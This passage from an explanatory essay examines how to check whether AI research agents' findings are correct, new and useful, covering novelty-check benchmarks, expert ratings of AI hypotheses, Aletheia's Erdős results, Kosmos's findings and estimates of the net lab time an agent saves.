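1. Break the hypothesis into claims. This one has at least four: flippase genes become less active with age in these neurons, the loss exposes the signal, the signal makes immune cells attack, and this explains why these neurons are vulnerable.
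2. Search for each claim, and for the combination, under several wordings. Some papers call flippases "P4-ATPases", and some describe the exposed signal as a loss of membrane asymmetry.
3. Search the full text of papers, since an abstract often leaves out minor results. Include preprints, theses and public databases.
4. Ask specialists in the exact subfield whether they have seen the idea, and whether it follows at once from something they know.
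5. Record the databases, search terms and dates, the people consulted, and the closest match for each claim.

The record should give a separate answer for each claim. The claim that the signal makes immune cells attack is old, and the second claim follows from what flippases are known to do. Only the change with age and the explanation of vulnerability might be new. Even for these, a search can show only that certain people looked in certain places and found nothing.

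An agent's own literature search can't replace this check. Gusev and Bernal Neira ask what "new" means when agents can't access part of the literature. If the closest paper is behind a paywall, an agent may report that nobody has studied the question, so a person with library access should repeat the search.

### Automated novelty judges

Most AI research systems that generate ideas include a novelty check. Typically, the software searches for papers similar to a proposed idea and uses a language model to judge whether any is too close. Early systems needed this check. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for copied ideas in 50 AI-generated research documents, and the experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it. The models that wrote those documents are long out of date.

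A novelty check has to reject old ideas without rejecting new ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*. For old ideas, they had a model rewrite each of 95 recent machine learning papers as a research proposal in four disguises, ranging from a change of voice to a different theoretical starting point. Each check then compared each of the 380 proposals with up to 20 papers, once with the original paper among them and once without it. For new ideas, a model generated proposals from papers presented in 2025, and the team kept 400 that contained something researchers later published.

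One of the checks was a filter by Si and colleagues, who had studied AI-generated research ideas. Others came from the research systems AI Scientist, CoI-Agent and AutoResearchClaw. ClaimNov is Liu and colleagues' own check.

| Check | Disguised copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96% |
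| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Si and colleagues' filter caught every copy, but only because it rejected almost every proposal. It rejected nearly as many when the original paper was missing, so it was mostly detecting a general resemblance to the field. AutoResearchClaw's check missed most of the copies because it compares wording.

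ClaimNov works claim by claim, much like the manual check above. A language model extracts up to four claims from a proposal and compares each with the 10 to 40 most similar claims from earlier papers. It rates each earlier claim from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (covers the new claim fully), and the software converts the rating to a number from 0 to 1:

e = (rating − 1) / 4

It then sorts the matches from closest to most distant and takes a weighted average in which each match counts half as much as the one before. The claim's novelty is one minus this average. Finally, a stronger model reads the proposal's claims, the matches and their ratings, and decides whether to reject the proposal.

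The final reading is important because the score can be misleading. Suppose one earlier paper fully covers a claim and nine others only share its topic, which earns them a rating of 2. The weighted average is 0.63, so the novelty is 0.37, even though the claim isn't new. Without the final reading, Liu and colleagues caught 349 copies instead of 367.

A stricter rule rejects too many publishable ideas. When ClaimNov rejected any proposal with a central claim that earlier work seemed to cover, it caught all 380 copies but also rejected 57% of the ideas that researchers later published. Most good research repeats something known and adds to it, so a useful check has to identify which part is old without rejecting the rest.

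ClaimNov's results depend on it being given the right paper. If a search found the original only half the time, the rejection rate for copies would fall from 97% to about 51%. Liu and colleagues didn't test searches of the whole literature, and their data covers only AI research. The same model wrote the disguises and made the final decisions, which may have affected the results.

Partial overlaps are harder to find than full copies. In a separate test, the team used 160 proposals based on papers with a contribution that, according to a conference reviewer, had already appeared in a specific earlier paper. ClaimNov ranked that earlier paper first for only 21% of the proposals, and a simple search for similar text did so for 37%, even though there were only about 20 papers to choose from. A scientist should therefore treat a "novel" verdict as a reason to start a proper search.

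### What scientists thought of AI hypotheses

Scientists who have worked on a question should be better judges of new ideas about it. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge hypotheses that AI had generated from the scientists' own papers. The team collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted from each preprint the puzzle its authors had tried to solve, the background, and their hypotheses. The team discarded cases where the background revealed the hypothesis, then gave the remaining puzzles and backgrounds to 26 language models, which proposed their own hypotheses.

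Each participating author rated five AI hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. After removing careless answers, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

The scientists preferred hypotheses that were likely to be true. In the statistical model of their willingness to pursue an idea, probability had a weight of 0.31, feasibility 0.13 and novelty 0.12. They also preferred hypotheses similar to their own, which they rated as more probable and more feasible but less novel. If the scientists who evaluated Kosmos had similar preferences, the findings they called valuable may have been the more familiar ones.

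The models rarely proposed that an expected effect doesn't exist. Human authors did this in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did it much less often. In 91% of the cases where the authors had proposed such a hypothesis, none of the models did. An agent could therefore produce many new ideas and still miss this kind, which scientists sometimes need.

The scientists didn't rate their own hypotheses, so the survey can't show whether AI's ideas were more novel than people's. They also knew that the hypotheses they rated came from AI. Senior scientists were less willing than the others to pursue these hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower for novelty, feasibility and probability.

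Bao and colleagues asked language models to rate both sets of hypotheses. On novelty, DeepSeek R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists' ratings don't support this preference. The models also rated almost everything as fairly good, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low scores, and the correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' was no higher than 0.35 on any measure. Newer models may do better than these 2025 ones, but a developer who wants to use a model's novelty ratings as evidence should first compare them with experts' ratings.

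A model the team trained on the scientists' ratings did better. In 69% of pairs of biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist had rated as more novel. Independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time, but the two tasks differ, so the trained model isn't necessarily better than a reviewer.

### 700 Erdős problems

Mathematics provides the clearest example of how few correct answers may be new. Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems during the twentieth century, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. "Open" there means roughly that at least one mathematician has looked for a published solution and not found one, but many solutions are in obscure places. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke list ten problems that Bloom's site hadn't marked as solved but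 for which published solutions turned up. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and people had solved some of them years earlier.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on all 700 problems that were then open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe what happened to the answers:

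| Stage | Number left | Reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked as open | 700 | |
| Answers that Aletheia's own checker considered possibly correct | 212 | The checker filtered out the other 488 |
| Answers that people could grade | 200 | 12 were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended |
| Technically correct answers | 63 | 137 had fundamental flaws |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | 50 relied on a reading that Erdős didn't intend |
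| Apparently new answers | 5 | 8 problems already had published solutions |
| Apparently new answers to a whole problem | 2 | 3 answered only part of it |

The 50 misreadings mostly came from ambiguous notation and definitions. Bloom's site explains which conventions it uses, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. In other cases, the site or Erdős had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. A machine-checked proof wouldn't have revealed either kind of mistake.

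Aletheia found the solution in the literature for five of the eight problems with published solutions. For the other three, it produced its own answer, and people later found an earlier one. One problem was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection contest for China's olympiad team. Another was answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. A prior-art check therefore has to cover full texts and sources other than research papers.

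Feng and colleagues checked the agent's logs and found no sign that it had taken these three answers directly from the earlier solutions. It could still have absorbed them in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Whether the agent recalled the answers or worked them out doesn't affect a claim about newness, because the answers already existed. It matters more for a claim about ability, since recalling a proof is easier than finding one.

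Searching for earlier solutions and checking that each answer addressed the intended question took longer than any other step. At one point the team thought they had nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they searched the literature and consulted outside experts. Even five may be too high, since *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved four open problems on its own.

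The team thought none of the five was worth a research paper by itself, and some were at the level of exercises for graduate students. One of the two full solutions follows immediately from published results. The other was more interesting, and mathematicians later worked with AI to extend it into a paper. If a developer had counted each of the 63 technically correct answers as a month of a mathematician's work, the total would have been more than five years.

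*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that Aletheia's 13 successes include solutions that the agent only located, and that nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. It would therefore also be wrong to say that Aletheia succeeded on 13 of 700 open problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by using 68 open problems that its creators chose in advance for their interest and difficulty. In September 2026, each attempt had a budget of $300, and a computer checked every solution. Only the newest model solved any problems, and its success rate of 3% puts the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000.

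### Results that people had failed to reach for decades

The more people have tried to solve a problem, the easier it is to tell that a solution is new, because somebody would have noticed an earlier one. Several results from the second half of 2026 are clearly new by this standard. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that certain points associated with the zeta function, called its nontrivial zeros, all lie on a single line. By 2020, mathematicians had proved this for about 42% of them. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, in August 2026 an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked an unreleased Claude model to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis, and the model raised the figure to more than 66%.

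In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, of about 4,000 it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The 372 included 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rank as the most important in mathematics. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he found by working with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, probably more than people have ever written in that language, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that both the formal statement and the proof are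 correct.

AI has improved quickly at mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people were mocking leading models because they couldn't multiply numbers consistently. In the months before that December post, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems.

A new theorem doesn't have to contain new ideas. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a June test of four AI systems on ten research problems, found arguments that differed from the human solutions on three problems, but the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published results. The Riemann result is new, but it may take years to learn how many of the ideas behind it are. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports Alpöge's statement that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and a number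 theorist's view that the argument draws on most of the field's work from the last 50 years.

It makes little sense to express such a result in months of PhD work. Nobody knows from experience how long it takes to prove the Riemann hypothesis by hand, because nobody has done it. Past attempts give only a lower limit. If 500 mathematicians had each spent a year on the problem and failed, we would know that 500 years of work hadn't been enough, but not whether 600 would have been. A step tally would give a silly number. At two minutes a page, reading 250,000 pages takes about 8,300 hours, or 48 working months, so the proof would be counted as four years of a student's reading.

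Torres also cites reporting that the proof took months of repeated work with Claude, guided by an expert, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The right specialist might have been able to solve some of those October problems in a few weeks, and for them an estimate in months would still be meaningful. For a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades, a developer could instead report how long it had been open, the best earlier result, how much an expert guided the work, and how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve.

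## Checking whether the results are useful and how much time they save

A research agent's finding can be correct and new but useless, such as the average number of commas in papers about kidney disease. Real cases are harder to spot, because a useless finding can have a small p-value and a plausible biological explanation. A reasonable test is whether the finding changes what somebody does next, such as which experiment a laboratory runs or which drug target it drops.

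### Statistical significance and scientific value

Kosmos's interpretations were much less accurate than its data statements in Edison's audit. Mitchener and colleagues think this is probably because the software tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable even when they aren't. They also acknowledge that the audit doesn't show whether Kosmos chose the analyses most likely to produce something interesting. A report could therefore get a high accuracy score even if its findings are unimportant.

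In the connectome run, for example, Kosmos rescaled the measurements from different species, and the distributions fell onto a single curve, as they had in the human study. Kosmos then compared the distributions in pairs with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and concluded that they were different. Mitchener and colleagues call this conclusion an error.

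The test was probably too sensitive for the question. With n neurons in each of two samples, the difference is significant at the 5% level when the gap is larger than about

1.36 × √(2/n)

The smallest statistically significant gap is 0.19 with 100 neurons in each sample and 0.019 with 10,000. With enough data, almost any difference between two species becomes significant, and the test doesn't show whether a gap of two percentage points matters biologically.

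The diabetes run has a different problem. Kosmos may have tested its ranking of genetic variants with the same data it used to build the ranking. It scored each variant by multiplying the probability that the variant is causal by one plus a number of points for supporting evidence. One of those points was for ChIP-seq data, which show where proteins attach to DNA. Kosmos then found that the highest-scoring group of variants had ChIP-seq support 3.3 times as often as the lowest-scoring group (p < 0.001), and Mitchener and colleagues take this as confirmation that the ranking works. But ChIP-seq support itself raises a variant's score. For example, a variant with a causal probability of 0.5 and two other points scores 1.5 without ChIP-seq support and 2.0 with it. Unless the check used separate ChIP-seq data, the top group would have had more support even if the ranking were useless.

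Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos often invents measures that tend to be statistically sound but hard to interpret. They argue that Kosmos doesn't have to be right every time, because such a broad search can reliably turn up true and interesting findings. That is fair if someone can pick out those findings without much work. But they also say that no automated method can reliably pick them out, so experts have to do it.

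### What the Kosmos findings still needed

The flippase hypothesis is the Kosmos finding with the best claim to be a new idea, and it could matter for Alzheimer's disease. Besides the repeat runs and the second mouse dataset, Mitchener and colleagues checked it against data from human brains, which fit it well. In the entorhinal cortex, flippase genes were less active in people at an early stage of tau build-up than in people whose cortex was still free of it. A region that the disease reaches later didn't show this difference.

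But all these checks used measurements of gene activity, so they don't show that the "eat me" signal appears on the surface of the neurons, that immune cells then attack them, or that restoring the flippases would keep them alive. A laboratory could look for the signal directly by staining neurons from young and old mice. It could then raise flippase activity in ageing mice and count the surviving neurons. The Kosmos run took at most 12 hours, and this study would take more than two years if it started from birth, because the mice in the original data were up to 28 months old. A laboratory that can get old mice could finish sooner.

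The paper says laboratory tests were under way for a different finding, the proposed role of SOD2 in heart scarring. Kosmos had suggested that a genetic variant disrupts the site where a small regulatory molecule, miR-222, attaches to SOD2's RNA. When the researchers checked, the variant didn't overlap with any predicted miR-222 site. A laboratory that trusted the report could have spent weeks testing the wrong site.

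The tau result is useful in a more limited way. On a scale where neurons turn from tau-negative to tau-positive at about 0.5, the proteins from the scaffolding around the cells begin to decline faster at 0.58. If that order is right, the scaffolding fails after tau has built up. This helps to explain how the disease progresses, but makes these proteins a less obvious target for preventing tau buildup.

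### Ideas before and after somebody tries them

Scientists usually judge an agent's ideas by reading them, but two linked studies suggest that this can be misleading. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues recruited more than 100 language technology researchers. Of these, 49 each wrote an idea, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated ideas on the same topics. Reviewers who didn't know where an idea came from rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility.

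In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues then randomly assigned ideas from the two groups to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper. Blinded reviewers scored the results. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas now had the higher average on many of the measures.

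A proposal can sound original because nobody has yet found that it doesn't work, or that a simple method does just as well. The scientists who rated the Kosmos findings as valuable and new were also mostly judging written reports. Finding out more takes a lot of time. The 43 projects took over 4,300 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

The ideas came from a model released in mid-2024, so they are poor evidence of what current models propose. Many current agents can also run experiments, at least in machine learning, and discard weak ideas before anyone reads them, as ScientistTwo does. A repeat of the study should let agents do this and compare only the ideas they keep. People would still need to carry out the ideas, because an agent may reject a good idea after a bad experiment, as happened in the six-day study of open-ended research.

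### What the 32 minutes left out

Many biological ideas need laboratory work that no current agent can do alone. These include the leads from the mouse-brain analysis that OpenAI, PerturbAI and Scripps Research announced in October 2026. The analysis took 1,946 agents 32 minutes, and OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* opens with the prospect of finding clues about Alzheimer's and Parkinson's "in minutes instead of months".

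The agents started only after the experiments had finished, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). Their data came from an atlas that Shi, Korshunova and colleagues had released in March in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (2026). To make it, the researchers disrupted 1,947 disease-linked genes and measured gene activity in about 7.7 million cells. The cells came from 74 mice, according to Orelli's *PerturbAI emerges from stealth with an atlas full of data* (2026).

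The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), reports that the atlas took months to generate and that the partners had been working together for about a year. Some of that year presumably went into building and testing the software for the agents. So the 32 minutes covers the analysis and the literature search, but leaves out:

- the animal experiments
- the development work
- the time experts spent reading the reports
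- every experiment needed to test a lead

The researchers estimated that a person would need several months to a year for the same analysis. EconoTimes reports that they got this figure by adding up an assumed time for each gene and each paper, and that nobody timed a human analyst. If "several months" means four, the estimate works out to between 21 minutes and a little over an hour per gene, including the reading. Those times are plausible, but a biologist would probably look closely at the 50 most interesting genes and skim the rest.

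The estimate also assumes one person working through the genes one at a time, whereas the agents worked in parallel. If all 1,946 agents ran for the full 32 minutes, they used a total of 1,038 hours. Twelve biologists could also split a year of this work and finish in about a month.

Experts compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which system had written each one. In 60 judgments, they preferred the report from the large group of agents 45 times (75%) and the report from a single agent 10 times, with five ties. 凤凰网 lists the criteria as novelty, strength of evidence, priority for follow-up and confidence. The 95% interval for the 75% preference is 63–84% if all the judgments were independent. If the experts who read the same pair always agreed, there were effectively only 20 results, and the interval widens to 53–89%. Both intervals are above 50%, so the large group was probably better.

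Experts preferred the group of agents to a single agent, but the comparison included no human report, so it can't support the estimate that a run equals months to a year of work. The experts may also have been impressed by the number of sources cited. In the largest workload, the group cited more than 700 and the single agent cited 11. A long list of references can make an explanation look stronger without making it more likely to be true, and the experts' preferences don't show how many of the explanations were right.

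One lead concerns DCTN1, a gene linked to a rare brain disease called Perry syndrome. When researchers disrupted DCTN1, genes for making cholesterol became more active, and the agents suggested that cholesterol transport might be connected to the death of neurons. This gives a laboratory a specific question to test, though the increased gene activity might turn out to be a side effect with no role in the disease.

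### How much faster the whole project gets

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer, with mathematics, where software can often check an answer immediately and at almost no cost. Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that evidence for the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

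An experiment can provide only part of the answer. If a lead has a 10% chance of being true, and an experiment comes out positive for 80% of true leads and 20% of false ones, a positive result raises the chance to 31%. A second positive result, from an independent experiment, raises it to 64%. If each experiment takes three months, the laboratory will have spent half a year and would still be wrong about roughly one in three leads that passed both experiments.

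Speeding up the analysis does nothing for those six months. If analysis makes up a share f of a project and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When analysis is 30% of a project, even an instant analysis makes the project only 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. Making the analysis ten times as fast already makes the project 1.37 times as fast, so cutting it further to 32 minutes adds little. The limit is 1.11 times for a project that is one-tenth analysis and 10 times for one that is nine-tenths analysis. A claim that a run equals months of work can therefore matter much more to a computational group than to a mouse laboratory.

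This limit holds only if the rest of the project stays the same, and a good agent might change that too. A 30-month project might spend six months on data collection, nine on analysis, and 15 on laboratory tests of five leads, at three months each, with only the last lead succeeding. Removing the analysis time shortens the project to 21 months. If the agent also ranks the leads better, so that the successful one comes second instead of fifth, the project takes 12 months and is 2.5 times as fast. If the agent ranks them worse and the successful lead comes eighth, the tests take 24 months and the project takes 30, as long as it did without AI.

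How well the agent ranks leads can matter more than how fast it does the analysis. A developer could check the ranking by having a laboratory test some high-ranked and some low-ranked leads without telling the staff which are which.

### Working out the net time saved

A laboratory that is deciding whether to use an agent can start with a simple formula:

expected net time saved = p × H − C

H is the human time that a usable result replaces, p is the chance that a run produces one, and C is the time people spend preparing the run and reviewing its output. C counts in full whether or not the run succeeds.

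Suppose a usable result saves 522 hours, or three working months, and the laboratory spends 95 hours whether or not the result is usable. With a 30% chance of a usable result, the expected gain is 0.3 × 522 − 95, or about 62 hours. With a 15% chance, the laboratory can expect to lose about 17 hours. It breaks even at a chance of about 18%.

| Chance of a usable result | Replaces 522 hours | Replaces 1,044 hours |
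|---|---|---|
| 10% | −43 | +9 |
| 15% | −17 | +62 |
| 30% | +62 | +218 |
| 50% | +166 | +427 |

The right-hand column uses six months, the Kosmos figure. If a usable run really replaced that much work, a laboratory would save time overall even if nine runs in ten were useless. A product can therefore be useful with a low success rate, but its developer needs to know H and p separately. A headline of "six months per run" gives only H, usually estimated from runs that went well.

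A 30% chance is not especially pessimistic. It is what you get if 40% of a report's main conclusions are sound and three-quarters of those are both new and worth pursuing. An agent with better judgement than the 2025 version of Kosmos could do much better.

Individual runs also vary widely around the average. At a 30% success rate, seven runs out of ten use 95 hours of the laboratory's time and produce nothing usable, while the other three save a net 427 hours each. A group that tries the agent on five different questions spends 475 hours, and one usable result saves enough time to make up for all five runs. The chance of getting at least one is 83%. A group that judges the agent on a single run has a 70% chance of concluding that it is a waste of time.

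Running the agent several times on the same question spreads the cost of preparation. If 35 of the 95 hours are preparation and 60 are review, only the review has to happen again:

| Runs on the same question | Chance of at least one usable result | Hours spent | Expected net hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 95 | +62 |
| 2 | 51% | 155 | +111 |
| 3 | 66% | 215 | +128 |
| 4 | 76% | 275 | +122 |

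Reviewing the fourth run takes more time than the run is likely to save. These figures assume that the runs succeed or fail independently and that someone reviews every report in full. In practice, an agent that fails once on a question is more likely to fail on it again, so the best number of runs is probably lower.

A full Kosmos report makes 75 to 100 claims, and reviewing 90 claims at 40 minutes each takes 60 hours. A laboratory can reduce the average review time by rejecting bad reports early. Suppose a scientist spends eight hours on a first reading of each report, then another 52 hours fully reviewing each one in the better half. The average time spent on a run falls from 95 hours to 69, and the expected gain rises from 62 hours to 88. But if the first reading rejects more than about one in six of the usable reports, the laboratory gains less than it would by fully reviewing every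 report.

An agent might save a doctoral student's time, while the review needs a senior scientist who knows the field. If an hour of the senior scientist's time is worth two of the student's, the 60 hours of review count as 120, and the expected gain at 30% falls from 62 hours to about two. The student may also learn less when an agent does the work.

These calculations depend on p and C, which a laboratory can find out only by keeping records. It would need to log the hours of preparation, review and repair for every run, including abandoned ones, and note a few months later whether anyone used the result. Ten or twenty runs would give rough figures for both. People's impressions aren't a good substitute, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

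### When review becomes the bottleneck

Review time grows with the amount of output, which agents can increase almost without limit. Gusev and Bernal Neira would need months to review what their own agents produced in a few weeks. They write that the bottleneck in their work has moved from producing results to reviewing them, and that they may lack the ability as well as the time to check some results.

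Such a backlog grows quickly. If the agents produce a batch of results every three weeks and the researchers need six months to review each one, then after a year of continuous running the agents have produced 17 batches and the researchers have reviewed two. Switching the agents off for most of the year would lose nothing, unless the researchers have some way of choosing which batches to read.

Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that much of the output looks like the small advances that make up most of a working scientist's research, so they can't ignore it as they could noise. It deserves a review that nobody has time to give. They also worry about what happens when researchers publish such work without that review. Journals assume that authors have already checked a paper and that reviewers take a second look, so adding reviewers won't fix the problem if authors haven't read their own results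 properly.

A survey of 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech found that, among those who reported that AI saves them time, 46% spend over a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The laboratory in the example above would be in this group, because the 60 hours of review are 38% of the 157 hours it expects to replace.

The other 54% in the survey spend a quarter or less of the saved time on checking, so they keep most of the benefit. But the figure relies on scientists' own estimates and includes only those who say they save time, so it leaves out anyone for whom checking used up the whole saving. It also covers AI use in general, where a typical task might be a piece of code or a summary that takes minutes to check. A report that claims a new disease mechanism would take longer.

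### Whether agents can do the reviewing

Gusev and Bernal Neira expect agents and proof checkers to take over part of the review, though they say that researchers are still working out how much and with what error rate. The error rate decides whether this saves time. Suppose an agent's review reduces the human part from 60 hours to 15, so that a run costs 50 hours including preparation. Suppose also that each time the agent approves an unusable report, the laboratory wastes 300 hours on experiments. With a 30% chance of a usable result, the calculation comes out like this:

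| Unusable reports the agent approves | Expected hours wasted in the laboratory | Expected net hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +107 |
| 10% | 21 | +86 |
| 20% | 42 | +65 |
| 30% | 63 | +44 |

Full human review gives 62 hours if the reviewers never make mistakes. They do make mistakes, so the comparison favors human review too much. Even so, the agent has to catch about four out of five unusable reports to be worth using, including those that are wrong for subtle reasons. In a field where mistakes do little harm, such as software testing, a much weaker reviewer would be good enough.

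Gusev and Bernal Neira also object to treating today's limits as permanent. They write that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and that since 2019 later models have overcome such limitations within months. A measured ability doesn't become outdated in the same way, because later models add to it. This is a good reason not to use the idea studies by Si and colleagues, or Kosmos's accuracy in 2025, to judge agents in December 2026. But it doesn't show that a particular new agent has overcome a particular weakness, so a laboratory that wants to rely on that agent should repeat the test.

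Some limits also have little to do with the model. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a recent theoretical argument that human effort will stay in proportion to the share of the work that is truly new, however capable agents become. If that is right, better models will take over the routine part of a project and leave people with much the same amount of work on the rest. Nobody knows yet whether this will hold in practice.

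Laboratory time is a firmer limit. Gusev and Bernal Neira want institutions to plan for automated laboratories, in which robots run experiments that an algorithm chooses, because these could make many experiments cheap. Automation would help most with chemical reactions, cell cultures and other work that a robot can run in parallel. It would help much less with testing the flippase hypothesis, because the mice must reach 28 months of age.
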